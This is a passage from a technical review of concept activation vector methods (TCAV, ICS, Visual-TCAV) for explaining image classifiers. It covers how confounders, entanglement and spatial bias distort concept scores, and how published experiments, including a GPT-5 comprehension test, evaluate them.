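Such a shared error arises when two concepts tend to occur together. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of images that contain several coloured, textured shapes. In the first of three versions, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. They trained a network on each version and measured the cosine between its CAVs for "red" and "triangle". The two CAVs showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second, and they were nearly identical in the third.

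They then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. In the second version, "red" also scored high. The network was almost certainly not using colour, since it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. The score was high because the CAV for "red" partly represented triangles.

ICS has the same problem. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ for the amount of triangle and $a_2$ for the amount of red. It recognises triangles and ignores colour, so its output is $h(a) = \sigma(3a_1)$. The correct CAV for "red" is $(0, 1)$. The next table compares it with an entangled CAV, $(0.6, 0.8)$, using $(0, 0)$ as the baseline.

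| Image | Change in output | ICS of "red", correct CAV | ICS of "red", entangled CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, $(1, 1)$ | 0.453 | 0 | 0.380 |
| Blue triangle, $(1, 0)$ | 0.453 | 0 | 0.163 |
| Red square, $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |

With the entangled CAV, ICS attributes most of the recognition of the red triangle to colour, and some of it even when the triangle is blue. For the red square, "red" scores 0.360 even though the output never changes. The displacement is positive because the image contains red, and the slope is positive because the network responds to triangles. ICS multiplies the two even though they come from different concepts.

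Concepts can also be linked because they exclude each other, and Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosines between the CAVs for such concepts. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". A high score for "red" could therefore partly reflect the absence of blue.

### When the classifier's weights miss the concept's direction

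A CAV can be wrong even if the concept images are unbiased. A linear classifier chooses the weights that best separate the two sets of images, and those weights may not point in the direction the concept moves the activation. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute the difference to distractors, which are signals unrelated to the concept that the classifier uses to improve the separation. They propose pattern-based CAVs, which model only the concept's own signal. When the labels only say whether the concept is present, this amounts to subtracting one set's average activation from the other's, as in *Visual-TCAV*.

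A small example shows how a distractor affects a classifier's weights. Let $s$ be the amount of stripe in an image and $n$ its brightness, and let the layer's activation be $(s + n,\; n)$. A classifier can recover $s$ exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights point along $(1, -1)$. But adding stripes moves the activation along $(1, 0)$, at an angle of 45 degrees to those weights. If brightness is the same on average in both sets of images, the difference between their average activations points along $(1, 0)$.

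With the class probability $\sigma(2a_1 + a_2)$ from the earlier examples and a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the two CAVs give the scores below. The third column shows the correct contribution of the stripes, computed by applying integrated gradients directly to $s$ and $n$.

| Image | Activation | Contribution of stripes | ICS, classifier CAV | ICS, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, dark | $(1, 0)$ | 0.381 | 0.095 | 0.381 |
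| Striped, bright | $(2, 1)$ | 0.197 | 0.049 | 0.395 |
| Plain, bright | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.302 |

The classifier's CAV correctly gives the plain image a score of zero, but it gives the striped images only a quarter of the correct value. The difference of averages is correct for the dark image but attributes the effect of brightness to stripes in the other two. Neither vector works for both factors of ICS. The displacement requires a vector that measures how much of the concept an image contains, which the classifier does well, while the slope requires the direction in which the concept moves the activation. The published formula uses the same CAV for both factors, but using a different vector for each (and scaling the classifier's weights so that one unit of stripe counts as 1) would give the correct contribution in all three rows.

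The difference may be smaller in practice than in this example. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a surprisingly high average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV in ResNet50.

### What high accuracy can hide

Researchers commonly judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier recognises the concept in new images. To test this practice, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained CAVs without any images of the concept. For "horse", for example, they first trained an ordinary classifier and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from other images without horses. The second classifier still recognised real horses fairly well. Across the 148 concepts, classifiers trained without the concept averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary ones.

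The two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as horses with pasture. The cosine probably overstates this effect, because the first classifier selected the second's training images, which would make the two similar anyway. Some of the false positives may also have shown animals that do look like horses. But the main conclusion still holds, because a classifier can reach 74 per cent accuracy without any examples of the concept.

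In their other, more direct test, they kept the object in each test image but replaced the background with a random image that didn't contain the concept. If the classifier recognised the object itself, its accuracy should hardly change.

| Type of CAV | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 |
| Classifier, pooled over positions | 0.848 | 0.571 |
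| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 |
| Difference of averages, pooled over positions | 0.823 | 0.539 |

Chance is 0.5, so most of the ability to recognise the concepts disappeared. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the loss. The difference of averages did no better than the classifier, although averages are more stable when there are few images. It also stopped improving with more training images, while the classifiers kept improving. If 99 of 100 pictures of horses show grass, the one exception hardly affects an average, but a classifier can move its boundary to fit that picture.

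These results cast further doubt on the CAV for race in the basketball experiment. Its classifier was 75 per cent accurate, about the same as the classifiers without concept examples, although the concepts and images were different.

If the "horse" CAV partly represents pasture, its ICS mixes the contributions of horses and pasture with products of each one's displacement and the other's slope, as with the red square. A zebra on grass would probably score too high for "horse" if the network treats grass as evidence for zebras. The same zebra on a beach would score lower, even if the network recognised its body shape equally well. An analyst might conclude that the network relies on body shape in one photograph but not in the other, when only the background has changed.

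The CAVs in this study did carry some meaning. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for "dog" across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With every type of CAV they tested, moving towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, while most other classes scored close to 50 per cent.

### Layers that disagree

The same concept images can also give different answers in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues proved that adding a CAV in one layer can have the same effect as adding the corresponding CAV in a later layer only if the layers have a particular relationship, which real networks are unlikely to have. For "striped" in ResNet50, even a vector optimised to match the earlier CAV did not reproduce its effect exactly. They suggest that CAVs from different layers represent different components of the concept.

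In Elements, the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer. Such contradictions are in the minority. Across 16 selected concepts and six ImageNet classes, the layers were evenly split in 2.1 per cent of cases, and at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 14 per cent.

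These figures are counts of signs, so they don't measure how far ICS values differ between layers. When ICS uses a fixed picture as the baseline, the total change in output is the same in every layer, because each layer's calculation uses the same two pictures. But ICS divides this total along a different CAV in each layer, so a concept could contribute 0.3 in one layer and −0.1 in another even if both calculations are correct. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting CAVs in several layers. An analyst using ICS should report the scores from all of these layers, since the layer with the highest score may just have the most contaminated CAV.

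### Checking a CAV before using it

Accuracy on held-out images is the minimum check on a CAV. Accuracy on the training images is no use for this, because in a wide layer the classifier separates them perfectly whatever they show. Held-out accuracy near 50 per cent is a good reason to discard the CAV. High held-out accuracy shows only that the classifier has found something that occurs together with the concept.

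The permutation test described earlier compares the CAV with others trained on shuffled labels. It guards against chance results, but it too fails to detect confounders. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the pictures, including the background, so a CAV that represents pasture easily passes the test for "horse".

Resampling the concept images shows how much the CAV depends on the particular selection and can also give an estimate of how far ICS has shrunk. The analyst divides her images into two halves and fits a CAV to each. If their errors are random and independent, the cosine between the two CAVs is about $\cos^2\theta$, which is also the factor by which a score from either half shrinks with a fixed baseline. A cosine of 0.25 means a score from either half is about a quarter of what unlimited images of the same kind would give. The score from the full set should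 shrink somewhat less. The halves must not share images, or the CAVs will look more consistent than they are. Like the stability test, resampling does not reveal an error common to all the images.

To find such an error, the analyst has to look at what the CAV responds to. She can sort a large image collection by how closely each image's activations match the CAV, and look at moderate matches as well as the best ones. The classifier's false positives are particularly useful. If empty pastures keep appearing among those for "horse", the CAV partly represents pasture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated synthetic images that match a CAV as closely as possible, and the images for "car" contained vegetation and pieces of road. Sorting real images did not reveal some subtler problems. Only a heat map showed that many CAVs for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, probably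 as a sign of sky.

Comparing CAVs with each other can reveal entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking whether the cosine similarities between CAVs match an expert's expectations. In skin lesions, for example, the CAVs for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should point in roughly opposite directions, or at least be less similar to each other than to the CAVs for other concepts.

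If these checks reveal a confounder, the analyst can try to remove it from the CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part of the "car" CAV that it shared with the CAV trained on false positives, and the road and vegetation became much less prominent in the synthetic images. But the shared part may include some of the concept itself, since things mistaken for cars often have something in common with cars. The analyst can instead add the misleading cases to the negative examples and retrain the classifier. For "horse", this means finding pictures of pastures without horses, and ideally also pictures of horses away from pastures, which are harder to find.

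## Why can the score not show where a concept is in the image?

Even with a carefully checked CAV, ICS contains no information about position. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra beside a striped fence, and "striped" scores 0.2. That score could come from the stripes on the zebra, the fence or both, and we can't tell which from the number.

### Three questions about location

The question of where the stripes are can mean three things. The first is where the network detects the concept, which may be on both the zebra and the fence. The second is where the evidence for the class lies. That probably includes the zebra's flank, but also its head and ears, which have little to do with stripes. The third is where the concept provides that evidence, which would be only the flank if the network uses the zebra's stripes and ignores the fence's.

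The place where a concept appears in an image can differ from the place where it contributes to the output, because a network can detect a concept without using it. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) studied a network that recognises manipulated pictures of faces. They extracted 16 concepts and drew two maps for each, one of its presence and one of its contribution to the output. Four of the concepts had a negligible effect on the output. One of these overlapped mainly with people's hair, so the network could locate hair but hardly used it to decide whether a face was fake. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) also define a concept's location and its contribution as different quantities, which their method has to compute separately.

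Integrated gradients on pixels shows where the evidence for the class is in the image, without identifying the concept. ICS identifies the concept but doesn't answer any of the three questions.

### Two sums multiplied together

In a convolutional layer, let $a_p$ be the activation's numbers at position $p$ of the grid, one from each feature map, and $v_p$ the CAV's weights for that position. Both factors of ICS are then sums over positions. The displacement is the sum of $d_p = (a_p - a'_p) \cdot v_p$, and the average slope is the sum of $s_q = \bar g_q \cdot v_q$. Multiplying them gives

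$$\mathrm{ICS} = \Big(\sum_p d_p\Big)\Big(\sum_q s_q\Big) = \sum_p \sum_q d_p\, s_q .$$

On a grid of 7 by 7 positions, this is a sum of 2,401 products. Only 49 of them combine the displacement at a position with the slope at the same position. The other 2,352 combine the amount of stripe in one place with the network's sensitivity to stripes somewhere else.

The formula doesn't determine which position should receive such a product. An analyst could assign it to the position where the network detects the stripes, which gives position $p$ a share of $d_p \sum_q s_q$. She could equally assign it to the position where the network is sensitive to them, which gives position $q$ a share of $s_q \sum_p d_p$. Both sets of shares sum to the ICS, but they can produce completely different maps.

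### A striped fence and a plain horse

The smallest example has two positions and one feature map, which detects stripes. A fence stands at the first position and an animal at the second. The network's zebra output, $h(a) = 0.3\,a_2$, depends only on the animal's stripes. The baseline is $(0, 0)$, and the CAV is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives both positions the same weight.

If the fence is striped and the animal is a plain brown horse, the activation is $(2, 0)$. The output is 0 for both the baseline and the picture, so the stripes contributed nothing to it. But the ICS is 0.3, which is the product of the displacement along the CAV (1.414, all from the fence) and the slope along the CAV (0.212, all from the animal's position).

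The arithmetic is correct. The CAV represents stripes at both positions at once, so ICS splits the actual movement, $(2, 0)$, into $(1, 1)$ along the CAV and $(1, -1)$ at right angles to it. The first part raises the output by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.3, but ICS reports only the first.

| Picture | Activation | Change in output | ICS of "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped fence, plain horse | $(2, 0)$ | 0 | 0.3 |
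| Plain fence, striped animal | $(0, 2)$ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Striped fence, striped animal | $(2, 2)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first two pictures get the same score, although stripes have no effect on the output in one and produce all of it in the other. Multiplying by the displacement was meant to stop a plain horse from getting credit for stripes, but it does so only if there are no stripes elsewhere in the picture.

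When the network is equally sensitive to stripes everywhere and the CAV has the same weights everywhere, ICS gives the correct total, and 48/49 of it comes from products of different positions. The share $d_p \sum_q s_q$ is then also the correct contribution of the stripes at position $p$. In this case, the analyst would be wrong to treat the products of different positions as errors and keep only the 49 whose positions match.

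This condition partly holds in some real networks. After its last convolutional block, ResNet50 averages each feature map over the whole grid, so the gradient is the same at every position. A CAV with equal weights everywhere would meet the condition in that block. In earlier layers, the sensitivity can vary across the image, as it does in the example, because a later unit may respond to stripes only when it also detects an animal's body nearby. Schrouff and colleagues report only total scores, so it is unknown how much this affected their results.

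### Layers with no grid or a coarse one

Many layers have no positions to assign a score to. A fully connected layer mixes numbers from all the positions, and pooling also removes the grid. After ResNet50 averages its feature maps, 2,048 numbers remain for the whole photograph, and moving the fence from the left edge to the right would hardly change them. Flattening a layer into one long list, as Kim and colleagues do, doesn't by itself lose the positions, because the analyst can restore the grid afterwards.

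The best evidence for ICS comes from layers with no spatial grid. Schrouff and colleagues used fully connected networks on BARS, and their clearest results on BAM came from the last layer of ResNet50. Results were weaker in the convolutional blocks before it, which still have a grid.

Even where a grid exists, it may be too coarse to separate a fence from an animal. The table gives the dimensions of the three blocks for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the usual size for ResNet50. The widths in the last column differ slightly between versions of the network.

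| Block | Feature maps | Grid | Numbers in the layer | Width of the region that can affect one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 401,408 | about 95 pixels |
| conv4 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 200,704 | about 280 pixels |
| conv5 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 100,352 | over 400 pixels |

In conv5, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so a narrow fence post falls well within a single cell. A cell's receptive field is the region of the photograph that can affect it. This region grows from layer to layer because each cell is computed from several neighbouring cells in the layer before, which were themselves computed from several neighbours. In conv5 it is wider than the photograph. Pixels near its centre usually affect the cell most, so the cell still carries some information about position, but a cell over the grass can respond to the zebra next to it.

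Earlier layers locate concepts more precisely. *Visual-TCAV* shows finer maps of church pews in earlier layers and attributes the difference to smaller receptive fields. But the same layers did not recognise "car" well, and a linear classifier may not be able to detect more complex concepts until later layers, where the grid is coarser. A finer grid also makes the CAV harder to estimate, because the classifier has to fit four times as many weights in conv3 as in conv5.

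Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and keep a list of numbers for each, have a different problem. The patches form a grid, but in every layer the numbers for each patch can draw on all the other patches. *Visual-TCAV* warns that the numbers for one patch can therefore contain evidence from another part of the picture. Elisha and colleagues also build CAVs for transformers, but they produce maps only for convolutional networks.

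### CAVs that depend on position

A CAV fitted to flattened activations has separate weights for each position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues call such a CAV spatially dependent, meaning that its dot product with the activations is always larger when the concept is in one place than in another.

To make this visible, they restore the CAV's grid and calculate the length of its weights at each position,

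$$n_p = \lVert v_p \rVert ,$$

which they call the spatial norm. They prefer the length to the average because large positive and negative weights at one position could cancel in an average. A position whose norm is close to zero contributes almost nothing to conceptual sensitivity. In ICS, it drops out of both sums.

Nicolson and colleagues then biased the concept images on purpose. In Elements, they placed red shapes only on the left or only on the right. In ImageNet photographs of striped objects, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. In both cases the spatial norms were largest roughly where the concept had been in the concept images.

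A CAV that depends on a concept's position can be useful if the analyst knows what it represents. For a network with a class called "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV score for "striped left" was high, while the score for "striped right" often didn't differ significantly from chance. This showed that the network's response to stripes depended on where they were. An analyst who doesn't know about the CAV's bias sees only a low score when a zebra is on the wrong side of the photograph.

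The next example shows how large the effect on ICS can be. The network is equally sensitive at both positions, with $h(a) = 0.3\,(a_1 + a_2)$, so one unit of stripe contributes 0.3 at either position. The baseline is again $(0, 0)$.

| CAV | ICS, stripes on the left | ICS, stripes on the right |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.707, 0.707)$, no bias | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$, slight bias to the left | 0.336 | 0.252 |
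| $(1, 0)$, left only | 0.300 | 0 |

A CAV can be spatially biased even when its concept images are balanced. Nicolson and colleagues fitted several CAVs for "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet, each with different random photographs as negative examples. Every CAV had its own uneven pattern of spatial norms, and only the average over many CAVs was uniform. With a single CAV, one zebra photograph may therefore score higher than another merely because of where the zebra stands.

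In the melanoma network, the CAVs for all the medical concepts had their largest norms in the centre, as expected, because the dataset requires centred lesions. In earlier layers, however, the "dark borders" CAV had its largest norms at the top, although dark borders can appear on any side. Randomly flipping the concept images made the classifier more accurate but evened out the norms only slightly. Schrouff and colleagues also used flipped copies, which may likewise have reduced the bias without removing it.

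Spatial norms are easy to mistake for a map of the photograph, but they describe only the CAV. The mistake is particularly tempting with the concept-forgetting baseline, which subtracts $\lambda v$ from the activation. The displacement at each position is then

$$d_p = \lambda\, n_p^2 ,$$

which doesn't depend on the photograph at all. A map of these displacements would look the same for a zebra on the left, a zebra on the right and an empty field.

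### What a user cannot check

*Visual-TCAV* points out that a high TCAV score is hard to attribute to the intended concept without seeing where the network detected it. The same is true of ICS. An analyst who sees a high score for "striped" may assume that the network responded to the zebra, which would be reassuring. But it could have responded to a striped fence, which would suggest that it might mistake other striped things for zebras. It could also have responded to grass and sky that happened to appear in many of the concept images, which would mean that the CAV is wrong.

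The third case does occur. *GCAV* (2025), which proposes a way to align the CAVs of different layers, includes maps of where ordinary "striped" CAVs match photographs of zebras. The matches tended to extend into the sky and the surroundings. The paper uses this comparison to show the advantages of its own method, and coarse grids probably account for some of the spread. Still, a person could notice the match with the sky by looking at the map, but not from an ICS of 0.2 alone.

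The score also doesn't separate how strongly the network detects a concept from how much of the image the concept covers. If the CAV has equal weights everywhere, faint stripes in all 49 cells can produce the same displacement as strong stripes in one. So among the three zebra photographs from Schrouff and colleagues, "striped" may have scored highest in the close-up because the network detected the stripes more clearly, or only because they covered more of the picture.

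An analyst can get a rough answer by painting over the fence and recalculating the score. If the score falls sharply, it probably depended on the fence. But painting over an area adds new edges. Elisha and colleagues avoid flat fills when they build their CAVs because boundary artefacts contaminate the activations. The analyst also has to guess which objects to cover, and each altered picture usually needs a new set of gradients.

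### What the CAV still contains

The lack of location comes more from using a single score than from CAVs in general. In a layer with a grid, the dot product $a \cdot v$ is a sum of one number per position, $a_p \cdot v_p$, and the analyst can look at these numbers before adding them up. They are 1.414 at the striped fence and 0 at the plain horse, which correctly shows where the network detects stripes.

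For a fair comparison between positions, the weights should be the same everywhere. Otherwise a cell can get a low value because the CAV has small weights there, even if that part of the photograph has plenty of stripes. *Concept Embedding Analysis* describes an older method, Net2Vec, that applies the same set of weights separately at each position but needs more detailed labels. *CE-FAM* (2025) explains that Net2Vec learns its weights from masks that mark the concept's outline in each picture, whereas a CAV needs only a label for the whole picture. Averaging a CAV over the grid also gives one set of weights, the pooled-CAV, without any masks.

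Finding the stripes still doesn't show whether they contributed to the prediction. In the fence example, integrated gradients applied to the same layer gives zero at both positions, because the fence's stripes have no effect on the output and the horse's activation is the same as in the baseline. Together, the two results show that the network detected stripes but gained no evidence from them, which can't be seen from the ICS of 0.3. The comparison is less conclusive in a real network, because a single cell may contain both the zebra's stripes and its mane. The cell can then match "striped" and supply evidence for "zebra" even if all the evidence comes from the mane.

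## How can a map of the concept be added?

To estimate where stripes supplied the evidence for "zebra", one can take a map of where the network detects stripes and multiply it, position by position, by a map of where its evidence for "zebra" lies. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi, Bianchi and Brambilla, first posted in 2024, reviewed version 2026) uses this idea. It works in any layer that has feature maps and produces a map of the concept and a score for each prediction. The mean of the scores describes a class.

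### Mapping where the network detects the concept

The map starts from the pooled-CAV, which has one weight per feature map, the same at every position. Let $u_i$ be its weight for feature map $i$, and let $a_{p,i}$ be that feature map's activation at position $p$ in the photograph. The raw concept map is

$$M_p = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i u_i\, a_{p,i}\Big).$$

The raw values have no natural scale, so De Santis and colleagues set one using the example images. They summarise the raw map of each example by its contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This mean stays close to the high values even if most of the map is empty. For a map with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, the ordinary mean is 1 and the contraharmonic mean is 4. The median of these contraharmonic means over the concept images is the upper bound, and their median over the negative examples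 is the lower bound. Raw values above the upper bound become 1, those below the lower bound become 0, and the rest are scaled proportionally in between. The result is the normalised map $\hat M_p$.

If each map were scaled by its own minimum and maximum, which would be simpler, some part of every picture would light up, even in pictures without the concept. De Santis and colleagues measured this on pictures with small coloured tags pasted into them, so they knew exactly where the concept was. On pictures without the tag, the average map value with this scaling was 0.44 for one tag and 0.27 for another, compared with 0.003 and 0.001 with the bounds from the example images.

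On pictures that contained the tag, the overlap between map and tag was 0.43 for the first tag and 0.45 for the second, where 1 is a perfect match. The maps therefore show roughly where the tag is, but not its exact outline. Wide receptive fields might explain this, but the coarse grid doesn't, because the researchers reduced the tag's outline to the same grid before comparing. A pasted tag is also easier to locate than most concepts in photographs.

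### From the map to a score

The map shows only where the network detects the concept. To find out how much the concept contributed to a class, De Santis and colleagues add four steps:

1. Apply integrated gradients to the layer's feature maps, with all activations at zero as the baseline and the class logit as the output. This gives an attribution $\mathrm{IG}_{p,i}$ for every feature map at every position.
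2. Discard the negative attributions and rescale the positive ones. For the class whose logit rises most from the baseline, they add up to 1. For a class whose logit rises half as much, they add up to 0.5.
3. Set the negative weights of the pooled-CAV to zero and divide the others by the largest, which gives weights $\hat u_i$ between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the rescaled attributions by these weights and by the concept map, and add everything up:

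$$A = \sum_p \hat M_p \sum_i \hat u_i\, \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_{p,i} .$$

ICS multiplies two totals for the whole layer. *Visual-TCAV* instead multiplies each activation's displacement by that activation's own average slope, then adds up the products. An activation in the fence region is therefore no longer multiplied by the network's sensitivity to stripes on the animal.

In the earlier example, the zebra output depends only on the animal's stripes, so integrated gradients is 0 at both positions for the picture with a striped fence and a plain horse. The concept map is 1 at the fence, but its product with the attribution is still 0. The next table shows all three pictures, with the attributions before rescaling and a concept map of 1 wherever there are stripes.

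| Picture | Change in output | ICS | *Visual-TCAV*, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped fence, plain horse | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Plain fence, striped animal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Striped fence, striped animal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

*Visual-TCAV* gives the correct contribution in every row. (In the first row, the rescaling would divide zero by zero, so software has to treat that case as zero.)

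The method is less reliable when two features share a position. Suppose the animal's cell contains both stripes and a mane, each with its own feature map at an activation of 2, and the output is 0.3 times the mane's activation. All the evidence, 0.6, comes from the mane. If the pooled-CAV for "striped" is $(1, 0)$, the method correctly assigns no evidence to the stripes. But if many of the concept images show zebras, the pooled-CAV may also include some mane, say $(1, 0.5)$. The method then assigns the stripes 0.3, half of the mane's evidence. ICS makes a similar mistake and gives 0.36. A concept map can't reveal this error either, because it is bright over the zebra with both pooled-CAVs.

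### What the rescaling leaves out

The rescaling keeps the score between 0 and 1, which ICS does not guarantee, but the score no longer shows how much evidence counted against the class. Suppose that the positive attributions for a class add up to 10 and the negative ones to −6, so the logit rises by 4. If this is still the largest rise of any class, a concept that accounts for 5 of that 10 scores 0.5. It would also score 0.5 if there were no negative attributions and the logit rose by 10. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the concept supplied half of the evidence for the class, not half of the change in the logit.

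This affects one of the paper's best examples, a photograph of an ox that a network classified as a dalmatian. De Santis and colleagues report that the concept "spotted" accounts for more than half the logit of "dalmatian", but strictly it accounts for more than half of the positive evidence. Spots are still a plausible cause of the mistake, and neither a heat map alone nor a TCAV score would have shown that for this photograph.

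The scores are also based on logits, which can make an unlikely class look like a serious competitor. For example, if the logits of two classes start out equal and rise by 20 and 15, the attributions add up to 1 for the first class and 0.75 for the second, even though the second class ends up less than 1 per cent as probable as the first.

As with ICS, the scores of overlapping concepts such as "car" and "wheel" aren't additive. De Santis and colleagues note this limitation and conclude that the method can't verify whether a list of concepts is complete. The method still needs concept images.

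Every term in the final sum is zero or positive, so even a meaningless pooled-CAV will usually score a little above zero. A small score should therefore be compared with the scores from shuffled labels, as in the permutation test for ICS.

### A test with misleading tags

To check the scores against a known answer, De Santis and colleagues adapted the caption experiment of Kim and colleagues. They pasted tags at random places and sizes into photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras: a "C" in a cyan square for cucumbers, a "T" in a magenta square for taxis and a "Z" in a purple square for zebras. They trained five networks, one each on data with tags in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pictures.

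They then gave 200 test pictures of each class the wrong tag, so that taxis had a "Z", cucumbers a "T" and zebras a "C". A network must rely mainly on the object if it still classifies these pictures correctly, and mainly on the tag if it fails. They compared each network's accuracy on them with the *Visual-TCAV* scores for the object and the tag in the last convolutional layer.

As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy fell, and it fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks mistook for taxis. The score for the cucumber fell too, while the score for the "T" rose. For taxis, accuracy stayed high in every network except the one trained entirely on tagged pictures, and the score for the taxi itself followed the same pattern. TCAV gave sensible results for the network trained without tags. For the other networks, it gave high scores to both object and tag, even where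 accuracy had collapsed.

The network trained entirely on tagged pictures ignored the "Z" and classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. *Visual-TCAV* correctly gave the "Z" a score close to zero, which rules out the obvious explanation that the network recognized zebras by their tag. However, the method can't attribute the prediction to the missing tags, because an absent tag produces no activation in its own feature maps.

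The architecture made the test easier than it looks. Each network averages its last feature maps over all positions. If a single linear layer then produces the logits, as is usual, each logit's slope is the same at every position and for every picture. Integrated gradients then gives the same result as multiplying each activation by the ordinary gradient, so the test doesn't show that integrating along a path helps. The test also doesn't include the fence problem, since the logit is equally sensitive to every position. The constant slope would also explain TCAV's failure, because the derivative along a CAV then has the same sign for every picture of a class, so any one CAV can only score 0 or 1.

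ICS might well have passed the same test. *Visual-TCAV* compares its results with TCAV, Grad-CAM and plain integrated gradients, but doesn't mention ICS. No published study appears to compare the two methods directly.

### GPT-5 as a judge

A correct score is only useful if a reader understands it. De Santis and colleagues tested how well explanations are understood, using GPT-5 in place of human readers. They took 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis and two of the networks, the one trained without tags and the one trained only on tagged pictures. For each picture and network, they produced one explanation each with *Visual-TCAV*, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, a common method that makes a heat map for a class by weighting the feature maps by their average gradients. GPT-5 had to say whether the object or the tag had mattered more, or that it couldn't tell.

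| Method | Correct | "Can't tell" |
|---|---|---|
| *Visual-TCAV* | 98.33% | 0.83% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.67% | 15.00% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.83% | 0.00% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. In 120 judgements per method, GPT-5 was right with *Visual-TCAV* and wrong with Grad-CAM 34 times, and the reverse happened only twice. But the researchers counted "can't tell" as wrong, and excluding those answers would raise Grad-CAM's share of correct answers to about 84 per cent.

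The judge also had an easier task with *Visual-TCAV*. It saw one explanation for the object and one for the tag, each with a concept map, a score and sample pictures of the concept, and only had to choose the larger score to answer correctly. With the other two methods, it saw a single heat map and had to work out whether the bright area was a cucumber or a tag. The result therefore confirms that the scores ranked object and tag correctly in nearly every picture, and that a reader can see this ranking in the display. It doesn't show whether the concept maps helped, because the judge never saw them without the scores.

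The test also doesn't show that people would do as well as GPT-5, which may read numbers more reliably than people and heat maps less reliably, or the other way round. In a study by Kim and colleagues, crowd workers using heat maps did no better than guessing on a similar question, but with different pictures and networks. A study with people would also have to include cases in which both the object and the tag matter, since the two networks in this test are the extremes.

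### Changing the baseline and the number of points

ICS scores can change greatly with the baseline. De Santis and colleagues tested their method by replacing the zero baseline with the average feature maps of random pictures, and then with random noise. They used five pairs of concept and class, such as "striped" for zebras and "honeycombed" for honeycombs, in seven layers of three networks.

On average, the scores changed by 0.009 to 0.027, depending on the network and the baseline. The changes were largest in the last of the seven layers, at 0.047 with noise. The order of the pictures hardly changed either, with rank correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99. These correlations compare different pictures for the same concept, so they don't show whether two concepts could swap places within one picture, which an analyst explaining a single prediction would want to know.

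The rescaling probably explains part of this stability. If a different baseline halves all the attributions, the rescaling largely undoes the change. The five concepts are also textures that more or less define their classes, so they may be unusually stable.

The number of points on the path matters even less. The paper's main results use 300 points, but with 20 points the scores differed by less than 0.002 on average. With 50 points, the largest average difference for any network was 0.0006, and the computing time for one concept and 200 pictures in InceptionV3 fell from almost 24 minutes to about five.

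### Removing the concept from the feature maps

The tag experiment used small networks. For larger ones, De Santis and colleagues removed each concept from the last layer and measured how far the class logit fell. At each position, they calculated how strongly the activations pointed along the pooled-CAV and subtracted whatever exceeded the average for negative examples. This resembles the concept-occluding baseline for ICS, applied to each position separately. They removed the concept in ten steps and then restored it in ten more.

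They did this for 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 pictures each, and grouped the concepts by their *Visual-TCAV* scores within the class. The table shows the average gain in the logit as the concept was restored. The last row is for a network trained to classify the gender of celebrities in photographs, for which they ranked only two concepts.

| Network | Highest-scoring concept | Second | Third |
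|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 4.23 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| InceptionV3 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| ResNet50V2, celebrities | 2.23 | −0.07 | – |

Concepts with higher scores had larger effects in all four networks. Within each class, the rankings by score and by effect agreed perfectly in three networks and in most classes of InceptionV3 (mean rank correlation 0.75). But each class had only two or three concepts, so perfect agreement is not very hard to reach.

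Removing the concept gives better evidence than the baseline test, because it changes the network's activations and measures the result. But the results are averages over 200 pictures, and the edited activations may not match those of any real photograph. The removal test also uses the same pooled-CAV as the score. If the CAV for "horse" mainly represents pasture, removing it removes pasture, and the score and the removal test will both indicate that "horse" is important. Restoring the concept adds no independent evidence, because it only reverses the same steps.

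### Comparing regions with CAVLI

An earlier method uses regions of the photograph instead of the layer's grid. In *CAVLI*, Shukla, Bharati and Turk (2023) combined TCAV with LIME, a method that hides parts of a picture and observes how the output changes. They divided the photograph into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and made many copies with some patches hidden. For each copy, they recorded both the class output and the conceptual sensitivity.

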